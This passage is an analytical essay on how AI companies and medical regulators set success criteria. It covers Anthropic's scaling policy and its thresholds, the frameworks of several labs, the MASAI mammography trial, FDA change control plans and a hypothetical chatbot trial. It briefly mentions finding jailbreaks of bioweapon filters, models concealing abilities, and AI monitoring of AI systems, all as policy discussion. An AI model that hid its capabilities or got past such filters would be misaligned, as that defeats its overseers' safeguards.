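Anthropic mainly attributes the third failure to a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they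 finish.

In these cases, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This was reasonable for its own models, but it made the case for restrictions less convincing to everyone else. A company that says "we can't rule it out" is unlikely to persuade a competitor or a legislature to accept a costly restriction.

The same difficulty arises with the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model was below the threshold then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing required judgments "more subjective than we would like". In April it clarified a newer definition, under which the threshold is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that capabilities must advance as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline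 rate, and that automated research, not additional staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR, a non-profit evaluator that read the unredacted report, calculated from the company's own figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. This disagreement was much better than most in AI policy because both sides were arguing about the same number. But they couldn't use it to settle the matter, because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%.

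On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The policy sensibly allows relying on expectations, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research that caused it is already over. But as Zinner points out, outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts confidential.

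The company was also still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, according to the filing. The policy does include plans for this stage, such as keeping central records of critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. But a company that makes an if-then commitment is supposed to settle the implications beforehand.

### What version 3 replaced

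Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are now among the industry recommendations. It also dropped the earlier promise to pause. After readers asked about this, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, even though the policy doesn't require it to.

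The company added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that Anthropic describes as nonbinding and promises to grade openly. It also added Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which set out how dangerous its models might be and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August breaks its case on misaligned AI into numbered claims, including one that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, and has a section on limitations. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, according to Anthropic (2026).

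Anthropic's main defence of the change is that it couldn't have kept the old promises on its own. It cites a report from RAND, a research organisation, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. If everyone expects a company to rewrite a promise when it becomes burdensome, the promise isn't worth much, and it is more honest to rewrite it early.

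A second defence is that pausing alone could make things worse. Roger Dearnaley made this argument in a comment on a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a less careful company does. By stopping, Anthropic would lower the chance to 60%.

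This argument depends on what the other companies would do. If a slowdown by everyone raised the chance to 95% (an invented figure), and a pause by Anthropic had a probability *q* of bringing one about, pausing would be the better bet when

0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.80,

which means when *q* is above about 57%. Someone who thinks that competitors would simply carry on should therefore support the change, and someone who thinks that a pause would shock governments into acting might not.

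Critics can reply that the pause was the policy's decision rule. Without it, a company can cross a threshold, report this accurately and carry on much as before. Anthropic also dropped the promise to pause just as its models were approaching the thresholds, when it would have started to matter. Through its wider strategy, Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that by staying at the front Anthropic also pushes its competitors to build superintelligence faster, and that this is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate.

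Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the company was meant to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. His evidence is that other companies take more interest in a safety practice when recruits who turned them down say it attracted them to Anthropic. This is some evidence of imitation, but Mowshowitz's objection concerns the ways Anthropic may increase risk, and neither of them has an estimate of the net effect.

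I expect the old rule also gave companies a strong reason to conclude that they hadn't crossed a threshold, since crossing one required them to pause. Anthropic may have found it easier to announce in November that it had met the research threshold because no pause followed. METR's review also supports the new arrangement, since an outside group saw the private figures and published its disagreement. But a more candid report reduces risk only if someone acts on it, and version 3 leaves that largely to Anthropic's discretion.

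### Three roadmap goals

Anthropic announced on 2 April 2026 that it had already met two of its roadmap goals. One was to launch "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong information security. The other was to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

Both goals specify outputs. Anthropic met the first by starting some projects and the second by finishing a report. Neither goal required the projects to make its models harder to steal or the company to adopt the report's recommendations. It is reasonable to list these as tasks, since nobody can promise a result from exploratory research, and Anthropic also replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects. But a reader who learns that the company achieved two safety goals in six weeks might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that something had become safer.

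A third goal was much closer to a success criterion. Anthropic has a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find *jailbreaks* (ways to get past its filters). It wanted an in-house method that could find them at least as well. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal, which is compared below with the six parts.

| Part | What Anthropic stated in February 2026 |
|---|---|
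| Outcome | Find jailbreaks of its filters against chemical and biological weapons, so as to stay ahead of sophisticated attackers |
| Measurement | A report on whether the in-house findings are "more substantial in aggregate" |
| Comparison | The findings of all the bug bounty participants |
| Threshold | Match or exceed them |
| Date | 1 January 2027 |
| Decision rule | None |

The company also said in advance that it had moderate confidence of succeeding, which is useful to record. On 19 October it announced that it had completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. To do so, it had built an automated system and compared it with bounties the company ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

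The weak part is the measurement. Suppose the automated system finds 40 jailbreaks that each work on one question, and a bounty participant finds a single jailbreak that works on nearly every question. Anthropic could defend either result as "more substantial". It could have avoided this ambiguity by publishing a scoring rule in February and asking outsiders to apply it. Finding jailbreaks is also only a step towards the outcome, because it protects nobody until the company fixes the weakness.

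Other goals mix an outcome with an output. Anthropic plans to introduce "systematic measures" to ensure that Claude behaves according to its constitution, the document that describes how the model should act. The behaviour is the outcome, but the company could complete the goal just by introducing the measures, which are the output. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic also promises to explain each year how it defines success for the company as a whole and what progress it has made. Because the definition and the evidence appear in the same document, the definition can serve as an advance criterion only for later years.

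### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same if-then structure. OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical", while DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" for each kind of risk. Both companies test a model against these criteria and must match its safeguards to the result. Zhu sorted the commitments in all the frameworks he traced into nine categories, including test methods, thresholds, security and governance. None is specifically about checking whether the framework itself reduces risk.

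The companies also share Anthropic's difficulty with acting alone. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so this if-then commitment can loosen as well as tighten. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would share. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, quote him as saying that developers shouldn't cross the limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone". The quoted proposal leaves the milestone to be specified later. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that developers could game the measure.

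DeepMind's research threshold used to be more precise. It referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". DeepMind later changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", removing the number and the baseline years, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic's experience with the figure of 1.97 suggests why a company might prefer the vaguer wording, but METR could not have done its calculation without a number.

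In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the frameworks, scoring all twelve against 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in other safety-critical industries and covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means much of the shortfall from 100% came from things no company was doing. One common omission was a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

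These scores measure how far the documents fall short of good practice elsewhere. They don't show which company is safest, because a company's document can be better or worse than its actual safety practices. They also become outdated whenever a company revises its framework.

### Changes that companies did not announce

To measure what changed in those revisions, Zhu collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that he could find, along with each company's account of its changes. Seven companies had published at least two labelled versions. He then compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, one commitment at a time.

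For each commitment in the older version, he looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. He also recorded new commitments. He counted a change as *material* if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who was responsible, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what consequence would follow. Replacing "we will" with "we may", for example, is material.

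Finally, he considered whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of the change. He coded the change as announced if the account identified it and its direction, as partially announced if the account mentioned only the general subject, such as "we updated our security commitments", and as silent otherwise.

Companies had published accounts of eight of the 12 revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, companies did not announce 118 (30%) and only partially announced another 134 (34%). A reader could therefore identify just over a third of the changes from the company's own account.

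| Revision | Material changes | Silent | Silent or partially announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 15% | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 31% | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 24% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 41% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 11% | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 42% | 67% |
| Microsoft first version to 2026 | 21 | 62% | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 25% | 71% |

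The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them. They contained 88 material changes.

About three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. OpenAI's revision included 30 such changes and two that strengthened a commitment. Anthropic's version 3.0 included 56 such changes and four that strengthened a commitment, and it added 26 new commitments. DeepMind's latest revision included six such changes and ten that strengthened a commitment. Companies announced 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment only partially or not at all, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened one.

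Some of the unannounced changes were not trivial. Anthropic did not mention in its account of version 3.0 that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI reduced its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to a discretionary clause on outside testing, and did not include this in its list of 12 changes.

Zhu doesn't accuse the companies of hiding anything. Summary writers tend to describe the themes they had in mind and miss the details, although this wouldn't explain why they miss weakened commitments more often. The share of changes that were silent or partially announced also depends on how finely one divides a document. It fell from 64% to 49% when Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments.

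The coding is the study's main weakness. Zhu designed the rules and made the final decisions, while language models from Anthropic did the first pass and all the reliability checks. No other person independently coded the documents. The models' codings matched well on which changes were material, but much less well on whether changes were announced or partially announced. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. Zhu also counted any change that moved in both directions as weakened, but excluding those changes lowers the share of weakened commitments only from 75% to 70%.

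For most of its smaller revisions, Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy that shows every edit, but it didn't do this for version 3.0, its largest. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU's code of practice requires a record of how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both rules with a general summary, and proposes requiring it to list each material change and its direction. I find this persuasive because the companies already know what they edited and the list would take them very little work.

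### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The policy didn't require the delay, but version 3.1 had left open this kind of voluntary pause.

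Amodei said the delay had two main aims. One was better security for the model's weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy it. The other was better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. The paragraph announcing the delay, which StanislavKrym's post quotes in full, contains no measure or threshold for either. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports Amodei saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay therefore has an outcome, a date and part of a decision rule, but the rule depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied.

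Outsiders also have no published schedule to compare the six weeks with. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied, perhaps rightly, that a fake pause would be so outrageous that someone inside the company would expose it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and nobody will be able to check the forecast directly.

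Whether two to three days counts as failure depends on the aim. If Anthropic wanted its next model to be harder to steal and better behaved, the date when dangerous capabilities arrive is the wrong measure, and six weeks of security work could be well worth having. But Amodei had argued for a broader aim two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that companies should slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him as hoping that this could gain "even an extra year or two". The training delay contributes almost nothing to that aim.

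Another of Anthropic's new measures, which should do more, is an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued this practice, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model and found a 37-day delay before superintelligence, which is still far short of a year.

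Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Before deciding whether to resume pretraining, Anthropic could still write down which attacks its security must withstand and which alignment results would make it wait longer.

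## Medical AI with acceptance criteria fixed before use

Medical researchers often write the kind of criterion that Anthropic's training delay lacks. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that began in April 2021, tested whether AI could reduce radiologists' workload in breast screening without missing more cancers. The researchers decided in advance how large an increase in missed cancers they would tolerate, and needed almost five years to find out whether the result was within that limit.

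### Two radiologists or one

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second catches some cancers that the first overlooks. This is a lot of work for a test that nearly always finds nothing, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a procedure that keeps the second reading for the riskiest images:

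1. Transpara, a commercial AI system, gives each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads the mammograms that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. The radiologists see the score. If it is 8 or more, they read the image unaided and then look at any areas the AI has marked as suspicious.
4. They decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. They call back the riskiest 1% by default, unless the alarm is obviously false.

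In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The image archive assigned each woman to a group at random after her mammogram, so neither she nor the person taking it knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out, so the results come close to describing ordinary screening.

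The AI sorted the images well. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 2,875 had a score of 10, and these women had 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. The 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7 had six of them.

### Why the trial counted cancers between screenings

The trial's primary outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are breast cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening (or within two years, if no further screening is due). They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. In earlier studies, 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, so better reading might have caught these earlier.

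The researchers could have counted the cancers found at screening instead, which would have been much quicker, but the detection rate is a proxy that can improve without any benefit to patients. Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads to needless treatment. This is a particular worry with *in situ* cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. In one study, an older kind of computer-aided detection raised the number of in situ cancers found by 34% without finding more invasive ones. Three-dimensional mammography also finds more cancers, but nobody has convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

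Interval cancer was the better outcome to measure, but fewer than two women in 1,000 develop one, so the researchers needed about 100,000 participants and two years of follow-up. Counting interval cancers also doesn't measure deaths. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial's published analyses didn't have breast cancer mortality or overdiagnosis as endpoints.

### The 20% margin and the early safety check

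MASAI is a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), first appeared three days before the trial began. By March 2024, while follow-up was still running, the entry defined success as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher with AI than without. To call AI superior, the researchers would need a rate that was lower by a statistically and clinically significant amount, but the entry gives no number for clinical significance.

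At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. The researchers chose the 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload, and someone who weighed them differently could reasonably have chosen 10%.

The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women had joined. If screening with AI found only three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual five, they could halt the trial. In September 2022, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, so the trial continued.

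This threshold guarded only against a severe drop in detections, since the AI group could have lost more than a third of its usual number and still passed. The check also came late, when about three quarters of the eventual participants had already had their mammograms, though it did have a numerical threshold, a date and a consequence.

In the early analysis, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, a reduction of 44.3%. Lång and colleagues estimated that this would save 4.6 months of one radiologist's work at 50 readings an hour, but they didn't measure the time saved. Because the AI group had more in situ cancers (60 against 38), the researchers didn't treat the higher detection rate as proof of a benefit.

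### A result that met the criterion without proving superiority

The main result came in January 2026, when *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported on almost 106,000 women. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), or 12% fewer interval cancers with AI.

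The margin applies to the whole confidence interval, not just the 0.88. The table compares the actual result with three invented ones, assuming about 93 interval cancers in the control group each time.

| Interval cancers with AI | Ratio | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.96 | Fewer cancers with AI, since the interval is below 1.00 |
| About 82 (actual) | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.18 | Non-inferior, since the interval is below 1.20, but not superior, since it includes 1.00 |
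| 93 | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.33 | Inconclusive, since the interval includes 1.20 |
| 150 | 1.61 | 1.25 to 2.09 | Worse by more than the margin |

The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This whole range is within what the researchers had agreed to accept, so the trial met its criterion. The trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance 41% of the time even if AI made no difference. The news site ecancer nevertheless reported that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

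The trial also met its criterion only narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of about 82, the confidence interval would have extended past 1.20 and the trial would have failed. If AI has no effect on interval cancers, a trial with this few of them has only about a one in four chance of succeeding. Lång and colleagues had expected at least an 80% chance with 100,000 women, but at the rates they eventually saw, the AI would have to prevent nearly a quarter of interval cancers to give the trial that chance. A failure would therefore have been weak evidence that AI was unsafe, and the registry entry doesn't specify what should have happened after one.

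*Sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening catches, made AI look better than the primary outcome did. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. *Specificity*, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. Sánchez gives the final detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. If the AI group had had the control group's interval cancer rate of 1.76 per 1,000, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%, so most of the gain came from extra detection. Gommers and colleagues found the improvement for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which makes it more likely to be worthwhile. Even so, the trial had registered sensitivity as a secondary outcome, so nobody could quietly make it the primary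 one.

Like the early trial of the surgical checklist, MASAI judged a safety question by what happened to patients. It has five of the six parts of a success criterion, and it has a decision rule for the safety check but not for the final result. Gommers and colleagues conclude that clinics may consider adopting the procedure, but no health authority had promised to adopt or reject it. Clinics that consider it will have to ask whether the result applies to them, since MASAI took place at one centre, with one type of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists.

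### Approving an update before it exists

The trial also tested only one version of the software, Transpara 1.7, and there is now a version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so there is no sign yet that the update would catch more of them.

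Nobody can run a five-year trial for every update. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether AI medical devices can go on sale, and a maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker get approval for specified future changes in its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

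- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the changes it intends to make, each specific enough to test.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, it states how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. This part includes the acceptance criteria.
- **Impact assessment.** It sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will limit the risks.

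The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and the current *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends the same three parts.

The protocol should also include a rule that if a change fails its acceptance criteria, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The maker can test again only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. The guidance is not binding, but makers must follow an authorised plan. Departing from it can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can then seize it.

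The guidance also tells makers to compare each update with the original device as well as the latest version. Suppose a device catches 90% of cases and each update may be up to three percentage points worse than the one before. After five updates, it could be catching only 75% without failing a test. The comparison with the original prevents this.

### From the official example to a real update

The guidance gives the example of a hypothetical intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the AI to give fewer false alarms. The maker's plan sets two acceptance criteria: the false alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a margin of the original device's. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers in this example, but says a real plan should include specific criteria whenever possible.

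Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three points. The retrained model scores 89%, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to +0.5 points. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker can release the update without a new application. With a smaller test, the same one-point drop might have an interval from −4 to +2, and the update would fail.

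In a variation on the example, the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins. Although this is better than planned, the maker has to apply again before advertising this ability, because the plan contains no test for predictions. In another of the FDA's hypothetical cases, the maker of ventilator software can't use the reference standard it had promised and substitutes a different one, so it also has to apply again. Medical journals often publish studies despite outcome switching, but here it would keep a product off the market.

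*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, uses chest scans to help diagnose a scarring lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and the new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan allowed sensitivity and specificity to fall by at most ten points each, and the update passed easily. On scans from 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% (interval for the difference −1.2 to +9.1 points) and specificity rose by 1.4 points (interval −0.5 to +3.7).

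Ten points is a generous margin for a device that starts at 41%, since it could lose almost a quarter of its sensitivity and still pass. The improvement amounts to about three more correct diagnoses among the 83 patients with the disease. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve. The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients, which makes the comparison more precise, but if the company keeps reusing those patients, later versions may come to perform better on them than on other patients.

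### How many devices have a plan

Most AI medical devices don't have a predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 17%. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5%, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The studies cover different periods and sets of devices, but plans were uncommon in both. Makers don't have to file a plan, and some may not intend to make changes that would need one.

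Outsiders can't easily judge how good the plans are. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, the test methods and the performance an update must reach, but makers can withhold trade secrets. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, only 77 had a summary that reported even the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. Without that information, patients can't tell whether a maker's acceptance criteria would protect people like them.

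The approach is spreading nonetheless. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where regulators from several countries coordinate their rules, published a final document on change control plans for device software in August, according to RAPS. Under guiding principles on the FDA's website, a plan should include ways to stop or reverse a change that fails its performance criteria.

### What medicine has that general-purpose AI lacks

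The Swedish researchers could use interval cancers as their outcome because screening specialists already judged their programmes that way, and the obvious comparison was two radiologists reading every image. General-purpose AI has no equivalent for most of its harms. People disagree about what counts as manipulation or unhealthy dependence, and a chatbot does thousands of different jobs, each of which can go wrong in different ways.

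Existing records also helped, because Sweden already invited women to regular screening and the researchers could match participants with a regional cancer registry. By contrast, even where people agree that an outcome linked to AI is harmful, such as suicide or money lost to fraud, official records seldom show whether the person had been using a chatbot. An AI company could supply some of the missing information from its logs, but it would know little about what happened after the conversation ended.

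The third advantage of medical AI is that a regulator can refuse to allow a product to be sold. A device maker writes acceptance criteria partly because it wants the FDA's permission to sell its product. No US agency has the same power over general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office can order corrections and impose fines, but companies don't need its approval before they release a model.

Medicine doesn't always use these advantages. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers found that it distinguished patients with sepsis from others only modestly better than chance, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sánchez also cites a study in which doctors became worse at finding growths without AI after they began using it routinely in colonoscopies. Their detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.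 The study wasn't randomised, but MASAI's criterion couldn't have detected such a loss of skill, because it compared only radiologists working with AI and radiologists working in pairs.

General-purpose AI lacks a regulator, an agreed outcome and good records. A legislature could create the regulator before the other two were ready, but without them the regulator would have little basis for refusing anything. An AI company could adopt a change control plan for its own updates without waiting for any of the three. It could publish a limit on how much more often a new version may give dangerous replies than the original did, and hold back any version that exceeds it.

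## A complete evaluation plan for one measure

A chatbot company could test a safety feature much faster than the Swedish researchers tested breast screening, because it controls who sees the feature and can measure many of the results within months. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends considering a randomised trial first, because officials can switch a digital tool on for some people and off for others. The guidance was written for AI in public services, but its methods also suit a commercial product. It supplements HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British finance ministry's manual on evaluating policies.

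The guidance is stronger on measuring effects than on deciding what to do about them. In its four invented cases, the evaluators never state beforehand how large an effect would justify keeping the AI. In one case, some officials use a tool that flags suspicious grant applications. They reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, while officials without the tool reject 5% of a similar number. The same share of rejected applicants appeal successfully in both groups, so the evaluators conclude that the tool hasn't led officials to reject more legitimate applications. But officials with the tool rejected about twice as many applications, so about twice as many people had to appeal to get money they were entitled to. With a decision rule, the department would have had to decide in advance how many such appeals it would tolerate.

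### A break reminder for users under 18

The company, feature and baseline figures in this hypothetical plan are invented. The company runs a companion chatbot. California's SB 243 already requires a break reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors. The company wants to add an earlier reminder, after 45 minutes of continuous chatting, so that teenagers lose less sleep.

The team starts with the theory of change:

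1. The app knows that the user is under 18.
2. The user reads the reminder instead of swiping it away.
3. The user stops chatting sooner than they otherwise would have.
4. The user doesn't come back ten minutes later or open a different chatbot. **(Weakest link)**
5. The user goes to sleep earlier.

The UK government suggests finding the weak points with a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which people assume that the measure has failed and propose reasons why. Someone would probably point out that teenagers can easily switch to another chatbot. Time spent on the company's app could then fall by a third without anyone sleeping longer. The company's records cover the first three steps, but they can't show what a teenager does on a competitor's app.

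The primary outcome therefore has to come after the weakest link. Twelve weeks after joining the trial, each participant answers one question: "On how many of the past seven nights did chatting with an AI, on any app, keep you up later than you meant to?" Three or more nights counts as a bad outcome. A real team would test the wording on teenagers first. Some participants will misremember, and those who have seen many reminders may be embarrassed to admit to late nights, so the team also checks the company's records of night-time use.

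The team watches for two possible harms:

- **Distress.** As Laestadius and Campos-Castillo feared, a reminder could make a lonely user feel lonelier. Participants complete a standard questionnaire on distress at the start, after six weeks and after twelve. The team expects about 10% to score above the cut-off for concern.
- **Interrupted requests for help.** A reminder could appear while a user is disclosing suicidal thoughts, and the user might leave. The law doesn't require the 45-minute reminder, so the company can hold it back whenever its software detects a crisis. Because the software will miss some crises, clinicians also review conversations that end within five minutes of a reminder.

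### The comparison group

The trial is open to users under 18 who, in the past four weeks, have chatted for at least 45 minutes without a break, since others would rarely see the new reminder. A computer randomly assigns half of them to get it. The other half get only the three-hour reminder, so nobody loses a legal protection. The company can update its chatbot during the trial if both groups get the update on the same day, but it can't change the reminder.

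If the company wanted to give everyone the feature, it could randomise when each user gets it. The UK government also suggests randomising encouragement, where everyone has access to a tool but only some people receive a message or training about it. That would suit an optional feature, such as a time limit that teenagers set for themselves.

Randomisation doesn't remove every problem. *Impact Evaluation Methods*, from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, lists the assumption that only the programme itself affects the outcome, not group assignment or being studied. Here, a teenager who logs off early might persuade a friend in the other group to do the same, and a survey about bedtimes might make both groups more careful. Either could make the reminder look less effective than it is.

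### How many users the trial needs

For an outcome that each person either has or doesn't have, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the rate without the measure and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², before rounding. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. This chance is called *statistical power*.

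For a fall from 2.0% to 1.0%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01² ≈ 2,316. The table compares this with a smaller effect and a rarer harm.

| Change in the rate | Users needed per group | Cases expected in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.8% | About 73,000 | About 1,460 |
| 2.0% to 1.0% | About 2,300 | About 46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | About 471,000 | About 47 |

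The last column shows why it is hard to detect an effect on rare harms. To show that a measure has halved a rare harm, a trial needs about 47 cases in the comparison group, however rare the harm is. If one user in 10,000 attempts suicide during the trial (an invented rate), the company would need almost a million participants across both groups to get that many cases. With 12,000 users in each group, it should expect about one case per group, and a difference of one or two cases would be almost no evidence of an effect.

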